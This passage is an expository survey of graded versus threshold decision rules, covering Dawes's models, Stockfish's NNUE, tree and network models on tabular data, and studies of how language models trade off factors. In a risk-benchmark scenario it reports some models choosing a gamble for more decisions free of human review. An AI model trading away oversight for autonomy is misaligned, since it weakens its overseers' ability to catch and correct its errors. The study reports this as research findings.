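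Methods that learn explicit rules also had trouble with the same welfare data. *Arguments, rules and cases in law* (Steging, Renooij and colleagues, 2023) describes one that produced accurate rules that didn't mention contributions, and another that had difficulty with distance. A third method did much better after an expert explained six of its mistakes. A learning method can therefore miss a condition whether it produces a network or a list of rules. The gap between accuracy and correct reasoning also appears in current language models. *Know Your Limits* (2026) reports better accuracy on legal questions without faithful use of the formal rules.

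 The models misread formal statements of the rules and relied on assumptions that the rules did not contain.

### Weighted sums that nobody trained

People can also write a graded solution by hand, without training. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reviewed studies that compared expert judges with weighted sums. He called a weighted sum "proper" if its weights fit known outcomes as closely as possible, and "improper" if they came from elsewhere, such as intuition or a random draw. In the simplest improper model, someone decides whether a high or low value of each factor is favourable, puts the factors on a common scale and adds them with equal weights.

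The table shows how strongly each kind of prediction correlated with the outcome, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. Each random weight had the correct sign, and the fitted weights were tested on cases that were not used to fit them.

| Outcome to predict | Average judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
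| Illinois students' grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Illinois students' grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Oregon students' later ratings | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the average judge every time, and they beat fitted weights in all but the psychiatric study. Dawes explained that fitted weights are unstable when data are scarce and may need 15 or 20 cases per factor before they outperform equal ones. The psychiatric study had 861 patients and 11 factors, or about 78 patients per factor, while the Illinois data had nine students per factor.

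Equal weights work because large errors in the weights often change the ranking very little. Take two factors, X and Y, on a common scale, with a correlation of r between them. Suppose the best formula is X + 2Y, but someone uses 2X + Y. The correlation between the two formulas is

(4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r)

The correlation between the two formulas is 0.80 if the factors are unrelated, which is the figure Dawes gives. It rises to 0.93 if the correlation between the factors, r, is 0.5, because candidates who are strong on one factor tend to be strong on the other, so both formulas favour mostly the same people. If r = −0.5, the correlation between the formulas is only 0.50, and the choice of weights matters a great deal.

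The method also requires each factor to push the outcome in the same direction whatever the values of the others. Bench-Capon's distance condition violates this because a long journey disqualifies someone visiting an in-patient but is necessary for someone visiting an out-patient. No weighted sum of distance and patient type can express that. The method can still work when the outcome is not an exact sum. In one experiment, the true value of an ellipse was the sum of pairwise products of its features, and an equally weighted sum of the features still correlated 0.97 with that value.

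Two quantities can sometimes be enough for an accurate prediction. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, retells Dawes's example of couples who recorded how often they had sex and how often they argued. Of 30 happy couples, 28 had sex more often than they argued, and Dawes reports that all 12 unhappy couples argued more often. In a study of bankruptcy, 43 loan officers classified 74% of firms correctly on average, while using only the ratio of assets to liabilities gave the correct classification for 80%. That ratio is still compensatory, because extra assets offset extra debts.

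### The evaluation of chess positions

Chess engines provide a much larger comparison. An engine searches possible moves and gives each position it reaches an evaluation, a number that estimates who is winning. Stockfish, a free engine stronger than any human, used a hand-written evaluation for years. Such an evaluation adds up many terms, as notes from the University of Vermont explain. It starts with the value of the pieces, then adds bonuses for well-placed pieces and terms for pawn structure, mobility and threats.

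A copy of the old source code, *nlproject / src /evaluate.cpp*, shows how finely people had set these terms. In the middle game, a knight that attacked no useful squares lowered its side's score by 62 points. The penalty was 53 with one such square and 12 with two. Separate values applied in the endgame. Although the code also contained some thresholds, an extra pawn could make up for a badly placed knight, so the old evaluation was already largely graded. The developers had also tuned its numbers by playing many test games.

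In August 2020, the developers of the chess engine Stockfish added a small neural network called NNUE, short for "efficiently updatable neural network". Its inputs are combinations of a king's square, another piece and that piece's square. There are 64 squares for the king, ten kinds of other piece and 64 squares for that piece, which makes 40,960 combinations. Each combination has 256 learned weights, for a total of about ten million.

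To evaluate a position, the network adds up the weights of the combinations present on the board, once for each king, which gives two lists of 256 numbers. It sets negative numbers to zero and caps very large ones, then passes the 512 results through two layers of 32 units to a single output (layer sizes from the Chessprogramming Wiki). When a piece other than a king moves, the network only has to subtract the weights for its old square and add those for the new one. The first step is a sum of terms, like the old evaluation, but the later layers let the value of one feature depend on the others.

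The network learned from millions of positions scored by a moderate-depth search. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation*, the network gained 92.8 Elo points over the hand-written evaluation in 60,000 fast games and 89.5 in 40,000 longer ones. Elo points measure playing strength, and a 93-point lead corresponds to scoring about 63%, with a draw counting as half a win. *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* reports that Stockfish 12, the first release with the network, was about 130 points stronger than its predecessor.

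For a time the engine used both evaluations. *Stockfish NNUE* describes a change that added about 20 points by keeping the faster hand-written code for positions where one side was far ahead. By July 2023 using both added only about two points, and the developers proposed deleting the old evaluation, which made up roughly a quarter of the program. Their reasons appear in *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux, compiled by Joost VandeVondele* (2023). The project's documentation dates the removal to August 2023, and Stockfish 16.1 was the first release without the old code.

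The same Stockfish documentation, on its *Syzygy tablebases* page, puts the old evaluation about 250 points behind the network, even though the network roughly halves the number of positions the engine can search per second. That figure probably overstates the network's own contribution, and the tests from August 2020 are a cleaner comparison. In a forum discussion, *Comparison between SF 16 NNUE and SF 16 HCE* (2025), Joerg Oster pointed out that the developers had since improved the search with the network in place, and that those improvements might not suit the old evaluation.

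People still help choose the network's inputs. For Stockfish 18 (2026), contributors added inputs that show which pieces are under threat. The project can now train networks on more than 100 billion positions. Dawes similarly argued that people are good at choosing the relevant factors but bad at combining them.

### Separating gradedness from capacity

A learned model may outperform hand-written rules because it has more data and more adjustable numbers, rather than because it is graded. Stockfish's switch from a hand-written evaluation to a neural network isn't evidence that being graded helps, since both evaluations were graded. The network's advantage must have come from something else, such as its ten million weights, the search scores it learned from, or its ability to let features interact.

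Dawes's equal weights beat experts without any fitted numbers, so capacity can't explain their advantage. The experts were not applying sharp rules, though. In the studies Dawes reviewed, a weighted sum fitted to a judge's own past judgements usually predicted outcomes better than the judge did. He and others attributed this to consistency, since the formula applies the same weights every time and a person does not. In the welfare experiments, the choice of training claims also affected accuracy. With the same network and the same number of claims, a better choice raised accuracy on the age condition from 52% to 86%. Bench-Capon also reported broadly the same results when he blurred the sharp conditions.

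A test of gradedness alone would change only how finely a procedure responds. Rounding MYCIN's certainty factors came close to this, and most of its recommended treatments stayed the same.

A calculation can isolate the effect of gradedness more exactly. Suppose several unrelated factors each follow a bell curve, and the outcome rises in a straight line with each of them. A graded formula adds up the factors with equal weights. A coarse formula does the same after replacing each factor with +1 if it is above average and −1 if it is below. Neither formula has any fitted numbers, but the coarse formula's correlation with the outcome is lower by a factor of √(2/π), or about 0.80, so a correlation of 0.60 would fall to 0.48. If the outcome instead jumps by a fixed amount whenever a factor passes its average, the graded formula's correlation is lower by the same factor. Whether gradedness helps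 therefore depends on whether the outcome changes gradually or at thresholds.

### Where a sharp rule is right

The law often creates thresholds on purpose. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, the largest food-assistance programme in the United States, sets conditions on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. An official cannot let a low income make up for failing a residency requirement. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) describes how California applies these conditions. Counties must send each applicant a notice that explains the legal basis of the decision. A learned score of 0.47 does not provide that basis, even if it predicts past decisions well. The paper proposes a system that compares the agency's explanation with the written rules and the facts of the case.

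A network trained on past cases also cannot resolve conflicts between them. Aikenhead (1996), in *The Uses and Abuses of Neural Networks in Law*, observed that when identical facts have led to opposite outcomes, a network can only output a compromise. This compromise is again the conditional mean, which may be a good estimate of how often such claimants win, but a court has to decide which outcome is correct. Aikenhead also saw the limits of written rules. He noted that in grey areas where many factors matter, experts often reach a conclusion first and then find rules to justify it.

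Even a capable learned model may apply explicit rules unreliably. *Bye-bye, Bluebook* (2025) tested language models on the rules of a standard American guide to legal citation. GPT-5.6 Sol got 42.2% of the tasks right, and 47.5% with its reasoning mode on. Many of the errors were in typefaces, but on one group of tasks it scored only 64.5% even when typeface errors were ignored.

Safety limits need a sharp rule when nothing can compensate for exceeding them. Suppose a lift can safely carry 1,000 kg. A controller that adds up points for load, cable condition and recent servicing might let an excellent service record offset a load of 1,300 kg. A separate weight check prevents this, and the controller can still use a graded score to decide when the lift needs maintenance.

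Legislators can combine the two approaches in the same way. In Rijsbosch's simplified version of Dutch childcare benefit, anyone above an income limit was ineligible. Under the actual scheme, the amount a family receives depends on its income, so it does not lose the whole benefit when its income rises slightly. Other conditions, such as using a registered childcare centre, remain strict.

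## Decision trees compared with neural networks on tabular data

Decision trees learn sharp conditions from examples. For years they were the standard choice for tabular data, in which each row is a case, such as a loan applicant, and each column is a factor. A tree's output changes only in jumps, while a network's usually changes gradually. For a long time networks did worse than trees on such data, although they should have done better if most real problems had smooth answers.

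### From one tree to many

The learning algorithm divides the training cases in two by comparing one factor with a threshold, such as a debt ratio of 0.35. It tries every factor with many thresholds and keeps the split that reduces the training error most. It then splits each part the same way until the tree reaches a size limit. Because each split uses a single factor, the tree cuts the range of possible applicants into rectangular boxes. If the loss is squared error, the output throughout a box is the mean outcome of the training cases inside it. A little extra income therefore changes the output only if it moves the applicant into another box, and then the change can be abrupt.

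Combining many trees makes the output more graded. A random forest trains each tree on a different random sample of the cases and averages their outputs. Suppose each of 100 trees outputs 1 below some debt ratio and 0 above it, and the thresholds are spaced evenly from 0.3 to 0.5. As the debt ratio rises, the average falls from 1 to 0 in 100 steps of 0.01.

Gradient boosting adds trees one after another, and each new tree corrects the errors that remain. Suppose a bank has four equally large groups of borrowers, with these average costs per loan:

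| | Low debt | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 6 | 14 |
| Low income | 10 | 18 |

A tree with one split does best by splitting on debt, with outputs of 8 and 16. These are 2 too high for people with high incomes and 2 too low for the rest, so the next tree splits on income and subtracts or adds 2. The sum is right for all four groups. It is also compensatory, since a high income offsets part of the effect of a high debt. In practice, the algorithm usually adds only a fraction of each correction and builds hundreds or thousands of trees. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are widely used programs that do this. The combined output still consists of steps, but the steps can be small where the outcome changes gradually and large where it has a real threshold.

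### Smoothing the training outcomes

In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (2022), Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux compared random forests and two kinds of boosted trees with four kinds of neural network. They used 45 data sets, with at most 10,000 training cases each in the main comparison, and tried about 400 settings per model on each data set. The tree-based models did better at every level of tuning.

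To find out whether smoothness was part of the reason, the researchers removed abrupt changes from the training data. They used the 15 classification data sets with purely numerical factors and kept the five most important factors in each. They then replaced every training outcome with a weighted average of all the training outcomes:

smoothed y_i = Σ_j w_ij y_j / Σ_j w_ij, where w_ij = exp(−d_ij² / 2ℓ²)

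Here d_ij is the distance between cases i and j, adjusted for how much the factors vary and how they correlate. The length scale ℓ sets how far the averaging extends. For example, three applicants might be spaced one unit apart along a line, with outcomes 1, 0 and 1. At ℓ = 0.25 the outcomes hardly change, but at ℓ = 1 they become 0.65, 0.55 and 0.65, which almost removes the dip in the middle.

The test cases kept their original outcomes. Even at small length scales, smoothing markedly lowered the accuracy of the trees but barely changed that of the networks. Smoothing at these scales mainly removes information about changes over short distances, so the networks had evidently not been using that information. The trees had been using it to predict new cases correctly, which shows that the irregular patterns were not just noise. Grinsztajn and colleagues connected the result to spectral bias.

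On an electricity data set, using the two most important factors and default settings, a random forest classified 85% of test cases correctly, compared with 80% for a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the plain type of network. The forest had learned abrupt changes along the date axis that the MLP had missed. The researchers could find settings that let the MLP learn these changes, but only with difficulty. Such patterns may have limited use, however. If prices behaved unusually during one week in March, knowing this helps with other cases from that week, but probably not with forecasts for the following year.

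Uninformative columns also hurt MLPs more than trees. The gap between them widened when the researchers added columns of random numbers and narrowed when they removed uninformative columns. A tree considers one column at a time, so it can leave out a useless one, whereas an MLP starts by mixing all of them.

### Slopes, diagonal boundaries and tails

Trees have the opposite weakness on smooth targets. Suppose the outcome equals x for every x from 0 to 1, and a tree divides this range into ten equal boxes. Its outputs are 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, so it is off by 0.05 at the edges of each box. A neural network can represent the same line exactly with a single linear unit.

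The tree also flattens out in the tails. Its output is 0.95 at x = 1 and still 0.95 at x = 2, even if the outcome keeps rising. More trees make the steps finer within the training data, but their sum stays constant beyond the outermost threshold. The flattening can also start inside the training range. If cases above 0.8 are rare and the algorithm requires a minimum number of cases per box, every case from 0.8 to 1 may get the same estimate of about 0.9. A network can continue the slope, though it may do so in the wrong direction.

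Trees have similar trouble with a tradeoff between two factors. In the loan score, extra income offsets extra debt along a diagonal line, which a tree can only approximate with a staircase. Grinsztajn and colleagues tested whether direction matters by rotating the data, so that each new column was a random mixture of the original ones. The networks then beat the trees, which had done better on the original data. The trees' advantage thus depended on columns such as age or income that are informative on their own. Well-chosen columns also help a tree. If it receives debts and income separately, it needs a staircase to approximate the debt ratio, but if the ratio is itself a column, it needs only one split.

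### Regular and irregular data sets

In *MultiTab*, Lee, Eo and colleagues (2025) compared 13 models on 196 data sets. They measured how much of the variation in each target came from high frequencies. The share was below 25% in 38 data sets, which they called regular, and above 95% in 43, which they called irregular. The table shows average errors for six of the models, scaled so that the best model on each data set scores 0 and the worst scores 1.

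| Model | Regular | Irregular |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.573 | 0.388 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 0.406 | 0.366 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.199 | 0.309 |
| MLP (plain network) | 0.395 | 0.497 |
| FT-Transformer (network that relates factors to one another) | 0.205 | 0.317 |
| ModernNCA (network that compares cases with one another) | 0.194 | 0.272 |

The MLP had the highest error of all 13 models on irregular data, and its performance there fell furthest below its own average over all data sets. But XGBoost's error increased slightly more from regular to irregular data (by 0.110) than the MLP's did (by 0.102). Because the scores are relative, the random forest's lower figure means only that it did better compared with the other models. ModernNCA had the lowest average error in both groups, though its lead over boosted trees was not statistically significant.

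These results only partly fit the smoothness explanation. Random forests and CatBoost did better relative to neural networks on irregular datasets, as the explanation predicts, but XGBoost did worse. The regular and irregular datasets may also differ in other ways, such as the number of cases. The smoothing experiment is better evidence about cause because it changed the targets while keeping the same cases and factors.

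Lee and colleagues also tested the models on skewed numerical outcomes, such as costs that are usually small but occasionally very large. When outcomes were fairly symmetrical, CatBoost and ModernNCA had almost the same error (0.250 and 0.255). On strongly skewed outcomes, CatBoost's error was 0.245 and ModernNCA's was 0.302, and most of the other networks also did worse than they had on symmetrical outcomes. The flat outputs of trees therefore did not generally put them at a disadvantage on long-tailed outcomes, at least when the test cases resembled the training cases.

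### Pretrained tabular models

The newest leaders are networks trained on a large number of artificial tables before they are given any real one. TabPFN, now developed by the company Prior Labs, introduced the approach. A user gives the network a whole table, including rows with known outcomes and rows to predict, and it returns predictions without any change to its weights.

Each artificial table comes from a randomly chosen rule, φ. *Seldon TFM family* (2026), a report by the company Neuralk-AI on its own pretrained models, sets out what such a network learns to approximate:

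p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, φ) p(φ | D) dφ

D stands for the rows with known outcomes. The formula averages the predictions of all possible rules, weighting each by how plausible it is given those rows. Suppose there are only two possible rules, a threshold rule that gives an applicant a 0.9 chance of repayment and a gradual rule that gives 0.5. If the known rows make the threshold rule three times as plausible as the gradual one, the prediction is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8. With more rows, one rule may become almost certain.

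A pretrained model can therefore give a gradual answer when it has little data and a sharper one when it has plenty. *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2026) cites 2025 work by Zheng and colleagues showing that TabPFN's effective bandwidth, roughly the range of frequencies it can follow, grows with the number of known rows.

TabArena, a public benchmark of 51 data sets, ranks models by Elo points and gives an untuned random forest 1,000. In the standings of 16 November 2026, the pretrained models LimiX-2, Kumo-Tabular and Seldon had 1,998, 1,971 and 1,904 points. In the full October standings, published in *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao et al., 2026), LightGBM ranked 25th of 99 entries with 1,411 points and XGBoost ranked 36th with 1,359, even though each was tuned and averaged over several versions.

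Boosted trees have also lost their clear lead among models without pretraining. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), Prior Labs' report on its September release, lists RealMLP, an improved MLP, as the strongest of these models on the TabArena benchmark. The strongest on the TALENT benchmark was CatBoost, which uses boosted trees.

The smoothness explanation still applies to plain networks trained on a single table, but designers have found ways to avoid the problem. TabPFN-3.5, Seldon and TabAbax all make small differences easier to learn by converting numbers into sine and cosine waves, much as Tancik and colleagues did with image coordinates. The artificial tables used for training also include rules with steps, so the networks learn to allow for abrupt changes.

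But models can rank high on TabArena even if they learn very irregular patterns poorly. Neuralk-AI tested pretrained models on an artificial table of 2,000 rows whose yes-or-no answer depended on the sign of sin(50x), with 5% of the answers reversed. The best possible accuracy was 94.5%. Seldon reached 91.7%, while an older model, TabICLv2, scored 50.0%, no better than guessing. Yet TabICLv2 had 1,561 points on TabArena in October, 150 more than LightGBM. On another artificial task, in which changing any one of eight factors reverses the answer, Kumo-Tabular scored only 67.4%, compared with Seldon's 95.4%, but it ranks above Seldon on TabArena. Neuralk-AI did not test any decision trees on these tasks.

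Training on smoother artificial tables may even help. Cheng and colleagues kept TabICLv2's design but changed the tables used to train it, and its score rose by 228 points for predicting numerical outcomes but only 12 points for classification. One change removed a distortion that had made the outcomes less smooth. They also changed the mix of rules and the treatment of categories, so the contribution of smoothness alone is unclear.

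### Tabular models under distribution shift

Tests usually use cases picked at random, so the test cases resemble the training data. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) instead tested models on regions, schools, insurance types and other groups that differed from those in the training data. It compared 19 methods on 15 yes-or-no tasks. The methods included boosted trees, several kinds of neural network and techniques meant to protect against such shifts.

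The losses varied widely between tasks. The best boosted-tree model lost 1.25 percentage points when predicting income in new regions, but 34.5 points when predicting whether students at new schools would answer a question correctly. On home-equity loans, where the shift was in an outside estimate of the borrower's risk, it lost 22.6 points. The researchers chose tasks on which well-tuned standard models lost accuracy, so these figures do not show the size of a typical loss.

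Neither trees nor networks consistently lost more accuracy when the data shifted. Across all tasks and methods, accuracy before the shift correlated at 0.81 with accuracy after it. Accuracy before the shift and the change in how common each answer was together explained about 99% of the variation in accuracy after the shift, leaving little for the type of model to explain. No method consistently beat boosted trees. The techniques meant to protect against shift made the drop in accuracy smaller mainly by lowering accuracy on data from before the shift.

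*Beyond IID* (2026) introduced a newer benchmark, BeyondArena, which includes pretrained models and has 142 data sets. Some have random splits, and others test on later dates or on entire groups missing from the training data, such as new hospitals. Pretrained models did best on small tables with random splits, but tuned trees and ordinary networks beat them on large tables and new groups. Pretrained models also seemed to have trouble with later dates, but many of those data sets were large. A statistical analysis that took size into account found that they had significant disadvantages only on tables with more than 100,000 training rows and on new groups. Several of the researchers had helped build the pretrained models that did badly in these cases.

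The type of split can also change which model looks best. When the researchers repeated the test with random splits on two grouped data sets, the ranking of the models changed substantially. A hospital network that tests models on random patient records could therefore choose the wrong one for a new hospital.

Pretrained models have improved since then, but not equally in all conditions. *TabPFN-3.5* reports that its model ranked first overall on BeyondArena, but that tuned MLPs still did better on new groups, later dates and large tables. On tables with up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best other models on new groups and later dates. In November, *Beyond Foundation Models* (2026) reported that a version of LightGBM beat Kumo-Tabular on new groups and large tables. These rankings compare accuracy after a shift, not how much accuracy each model lost because of it. But since boosted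 trees and MLPs can both beat pretrained networks on new groups, performance there seems to depend more on whether a model trains on the table itself than on whether it is a tree or a network.

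## How language models weigh several considerations

People now ask language models such as GPT and Claude to compare flats, loans and medical treatments, all multi-factor problems described in words. No one gives these models a formula for combining the factors. The weight a model puts on each factor comes from general training on text and later training on preferred answers, so researchers have to infer it from the model's choices.

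### Teaching a model new weights

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether a language model can learn graded weights. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, chose between two flats that differed on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each decision-maker, the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and 100 and put the attributes on a common scale. The right choice was the option with the higher weighted sum. Because the weights were random, Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones, so common sense about flats did not help the model.

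The researchers then fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker. The training data did not include the weights themselves. Each model then made 50 new choices for every decision-maker, and the researchers used these to estimate the weights it had learned.

They did this with logistic regression, which uses the same curve as the loan score. For options A and B, let d_i be A's advantage on attribute i, as a fraction of that attribute's range. The method finds the weights β that best fit the choices, assuming that

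P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + … + β₅d₅)))

Suppose the estimated weights are 3 for light and 6 for quiet, and the flats differ only in these. If flat A is better on light by 0.4 of the range and worse on quiet by 0.2, its total is 3 × 0.4 − 6 × 0.2 = 0, and the model should choose it half the time. If its advantage in light grows to 0.6, the probability rises to 0.65.

Across all decision-makers and attributes, the estimated weights correlated with the target weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. Each model had learned 100 different sets of weights at once, including which attributes counted against an option. Some of the remaining error probably comes from estimating five weights from only 50 choices.

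But a good linear fit doesn't prove that a model adds up weighted amounts. Suppose a model counts how many of the five attributes favour each flat and ignores by how much. Logistic regression would give it five roughly equal weights, as it would for a model that adds up the amounts with equal weights. If one flat is slightly better on three attributes and much worse on the other two, the counting model picks it and the adding model rejects it, but the two models choose the same flat in most other pairs. The regression also hides interactions. If a model took light into account only in large flats, the regression would still give light a single, moderate weight.

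Plunkett and colleagues also asked the models to state their weights. The stated weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, compared with 0.10 and −0.01 for the original models, which had not been trained on the choices. Further training on examples of correct reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for decision-makers outside those examples. The estimated weights therefore seem to reflect something the models had learned, though the researchers leave open whether the models were inspecting their own workings.

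### Price against quality

Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, studied how models trade off price against quality, which no one had deliberately trained them to do. They asked 12 models to choose between a standard and a premium version of each of 100 products, such as a chef's knife. Each version had a price and a description, and GPT 5.4 scored the quality of each description from 0 to 100.

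For the ten models in this part of the analysis, doubling the ratio of the premium price to the standard price lowered the share of premium choices by 15 percentage points on average. Doubling the ratio of the quality scores raised that share by 44 points. All ten models responded to both factors in the right direction.

The average model also chose the premium version more than twice as often when the question presented the purchase as a pleasure rather than a practical matter. Calling it a treat instead of an ordinary purchase had the largest effect, raising premium choices by 248%. This may be reasonable, since someone who wants a treat may care more about quality. Paying with a gift card instead of from a bank account raised premium choices by 36%, which is harder to justify because the buyer could keep any unspent money in both cases.

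The study tested a theory of human choice which predicts that people who see a purchase as a pleasure give more weight to quality and less to price. Only 26% of the combinations of model and context showed both changes, while 62% showed one and 12% showed the opposite of both. Context therefore pushed the models towards the premium version without consistently changing how they traded price against quality.

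Context moved the scores most when a model was otherwise close to undecided. A fixed addition to the premium version's score would also change close decisions more often than clear ones, but it would move the scores equally in every case. The researchers suggest that a model first sorts the purchase into a category, and that context has the most influence when the category is unclear. Neither larger models nor step-by-step reasoning reliably reduced the effect.

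### Money against discomfort

*Cash or Comfort?* (Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, 2025) tested six models as personal assistants that had to accept or refuse money on a user's behalf in exchange for a longer wait, a walk, a delayed meal or a painful electric shock. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now several generations old, so the exact prices they accepted are weak evidence about current systems.

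The researchers defined a model's price as the payment at which it accepted half the time. For an hour's wait, prices ranged from €0.20 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to €11.09 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most models switched from refusal to acceptance within a narrow range of payments, and they usually accepted more often as the payment rose and less often as the discomfort increased. Five of the six models had similar prices for an hour's wait and a five-kilometre walk, which takes about an hour.

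Some responses were brittle. In at least one scenario, every model rejected or undervalued money that came with no discomfort. When asked why, models often replied that such an offer was suspicious. People also react this way to free offers. Some models also tended to refuse round payments of €10, €100 or €1,000. Others accepted very little. In the paper's results, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted about €1 for waits of up to five hours, while its abstract gives the example of €1 for ten hours. Rewording the question could also change a model's price considerably.

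### Sharp choices and graded scores

An abrupt switch from "no" to "yes" doesn't show that the underlying preference is abrupt. Before a language model answers, it computes a score for every possible next word. If "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers, and Δ is the score for "yes" minus the score for "no", then

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/T))

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the answer. Suppose Δ is 0 for a payment of €5 and rises by 1 with each extra euro. At T = 1, the model accepts €4 in 27% of cases and €6 in 73%. At T = 0.1, it accepts €4 in 0.005% of cases and €6 in 99.995%. At T = 0, it always gives the answer with the higher score, so it refuses €4.99 and accepts €5.01, even though the scores change with the payment as gradually as they do at the other two temperatures.

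Temperature can't explain the abrupt switches that Cedro and colleagues found, because they used T = 1 and asked every question five times. In their tests, Δ itself must have changed quickly near the boundary. The tradeoff can still be graded. If the payment a model requires rises steadily with the length of the wait, the model is trading money against time, however abruptly it switches at any particular length. The bank's cutoff on its loan score works the same way. A model that accepts €9 and €11 but refuses €10 has a different problem, because no score that rises steadily with the payment can produce that pattern.

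Researchers can read the scores behind a model's yes-or-no answers, as Sun and colleagues did. When a company doesn't reveal its model's scores, researchers can change a second factor and measure how far the boundary between yes and no moves.

### Risk as the stakes rise

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) measured such boundaries for gambles. A model chose between a sure amount and a gamble with equal chances of a low and a high payoff. The smallest gamble paid $5 or $15, for an average of $10, and the largest paid $5 million or $15 million. For each gamble, the researchers offered 41 sure amounts, 50 times each, to find the one the model valued as much as the gamble.

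The table shows how far this amount fell below the gamble's average payoff. A 15% discount on the largest gamble means the model valued it at $8.5 million.

| Model | Discount at $10 | Discount at $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0% | about 8% |

These four models became gradually more cautious as the stakes rose a millionfold, much as people do when they gamble with real money. Two smaller models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of the average payoff throughout. The researchers could not say why the larger models responded to the stakes. Those models may have copied human behaviour from their training text, or later safety training may have made them more careful at higher stakes.

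The boundary therefore moved gradually with the stakes, but the switch at the boundary was usually abrupt. Most frontier models went from always gambling to always taking the sure amount between one offer and the next. Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro often switched over a wider range of offers.

The researchers attribute much of this sharpness to newer models' tendency to calculate the gamble's average payoff and pick whichever option is worth more. A gamble between 0 and 20 tokens has an average payoff of 10, so a model doing this always refuses a sure 9 and accepts a sure 11. The procedure weighs payoffs in a graded, compensatory way, but it leaves out anything the question does not express as a number.

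In one realistic scenario, an AI system chose between a guaranteed number of decisions per 100 that it could make without human review and a gamble with equal chances of 80 and 10. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the gamble over a guaranteed 34 after comparing that number with the gamble's average of 45. Claude Opus 5 accepted a guaranteed 14, explaining that oversight catches its errors and that it didn't value independence for its own sake. Opus 5 was strongly cautious in six of the 13 realistic scenarios, while most other models nearly always chose the option with the higher average payoff.

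Older models had responded more to the details of a scenario. Two other language models classified the explanations that accompanied the choices. Among choices that matched the higher average payoff, the share of explanations that never engaged with the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. The older models could usually calculate the average too, but they more often chose against it because of the scenario. The researchers acknowledge that a written explanation may not reveal what determined the choice, but the choices themselves also became less sensitive to the scenario in several model families.

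Mikaelson and colleagues also concluded that two considerations, who received the payoff and whether the tokens were worth money, added up without interacting, but their experiment could not test this. Gemini 3.8 Flash's switching point fell by 0.39 tokens when the tokens went to a person instead of to the model itself, and by another 0.67 when each of the person's tokens was worth $10, for a total of 1.06. Two successive steps always add up to the total change, even if the considerations interact. Testing for an interaction would also require a case in which the model itself received money, which the experiment did not include.

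### Lives saved and money won

In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the ratio of lives an action would save to lives it would sacrifice, from 1:10 to 10:1. When the dilemmas were presented as text, most of the six models chose to act more often as the ratio rose. LLaMA-3.2-90B's rate of choosing to act increased from about 10% to 60%.

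When the same dilemmas were shown as images containing the text, this model's rate stayed between 30% and 35% whatever the ratio. The models could read the text accurately, and when they first described the image in words and then decided from that description, they responded much as they had to the text version. Visual input itself therefore seems to have made them less sensitive to the numbers. These are older models, and the larger of the two Qwen models was more consistent between text and images than the smaller one.

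The smooth curves for text do not prove that the models weighed lives gradually, because each curve averages nine dilemmas in eight versions. If a model switches abruptly at a different ratio in each dilemma, the average will still rise gradually, like the average of many decision trees.

Sensitivity to size can also depend on whether a model sees several amounts together. In Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, models rated how good or bad it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12. The researchers fitted curves of the form

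rating = β × amount^ρ

When ρ = 1, doubling the amount doubles the rating. At smaller values, each extra pound adds less than the one before. When nine models rated each amount in a separate question, ρ ranged from 0.01 to 0.37. At ρ = 0.2, a sixtyfold increase from £0.20 to £12 multiplies the rating by only 2.3. At ρ = 0.01, the same increase multiplies it by 1.04, so the rating depends on whether the model has won or lost and hardly on the amount.

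Two of the models also rated all the amounts in a single question. Their values of ρ were then between 0.87 and 0.98, so their ratings were nearly proportional to the amounts. At 0.98, the same sixtyfold increase multiplies the rating by 55. A model that scores options one at a time may therefore give similar scores to small and large benefits, even if it can distinguish them when it rates them together.

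The compression in the ratings did not appear when models chose between a gamble and a sure amount, a choice that always involves more than one amount. Five of the nine models took the gamble at least 94% of the time when its average payoff was higher than the sure amount, and at most 10% of the time when it was lower. The other four followed the averages less closely. Llama 4 Maverick hardly responded to them, taking the gamble 32% of the time when its average was higher and 23% when it was lower.

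### Groups of agents

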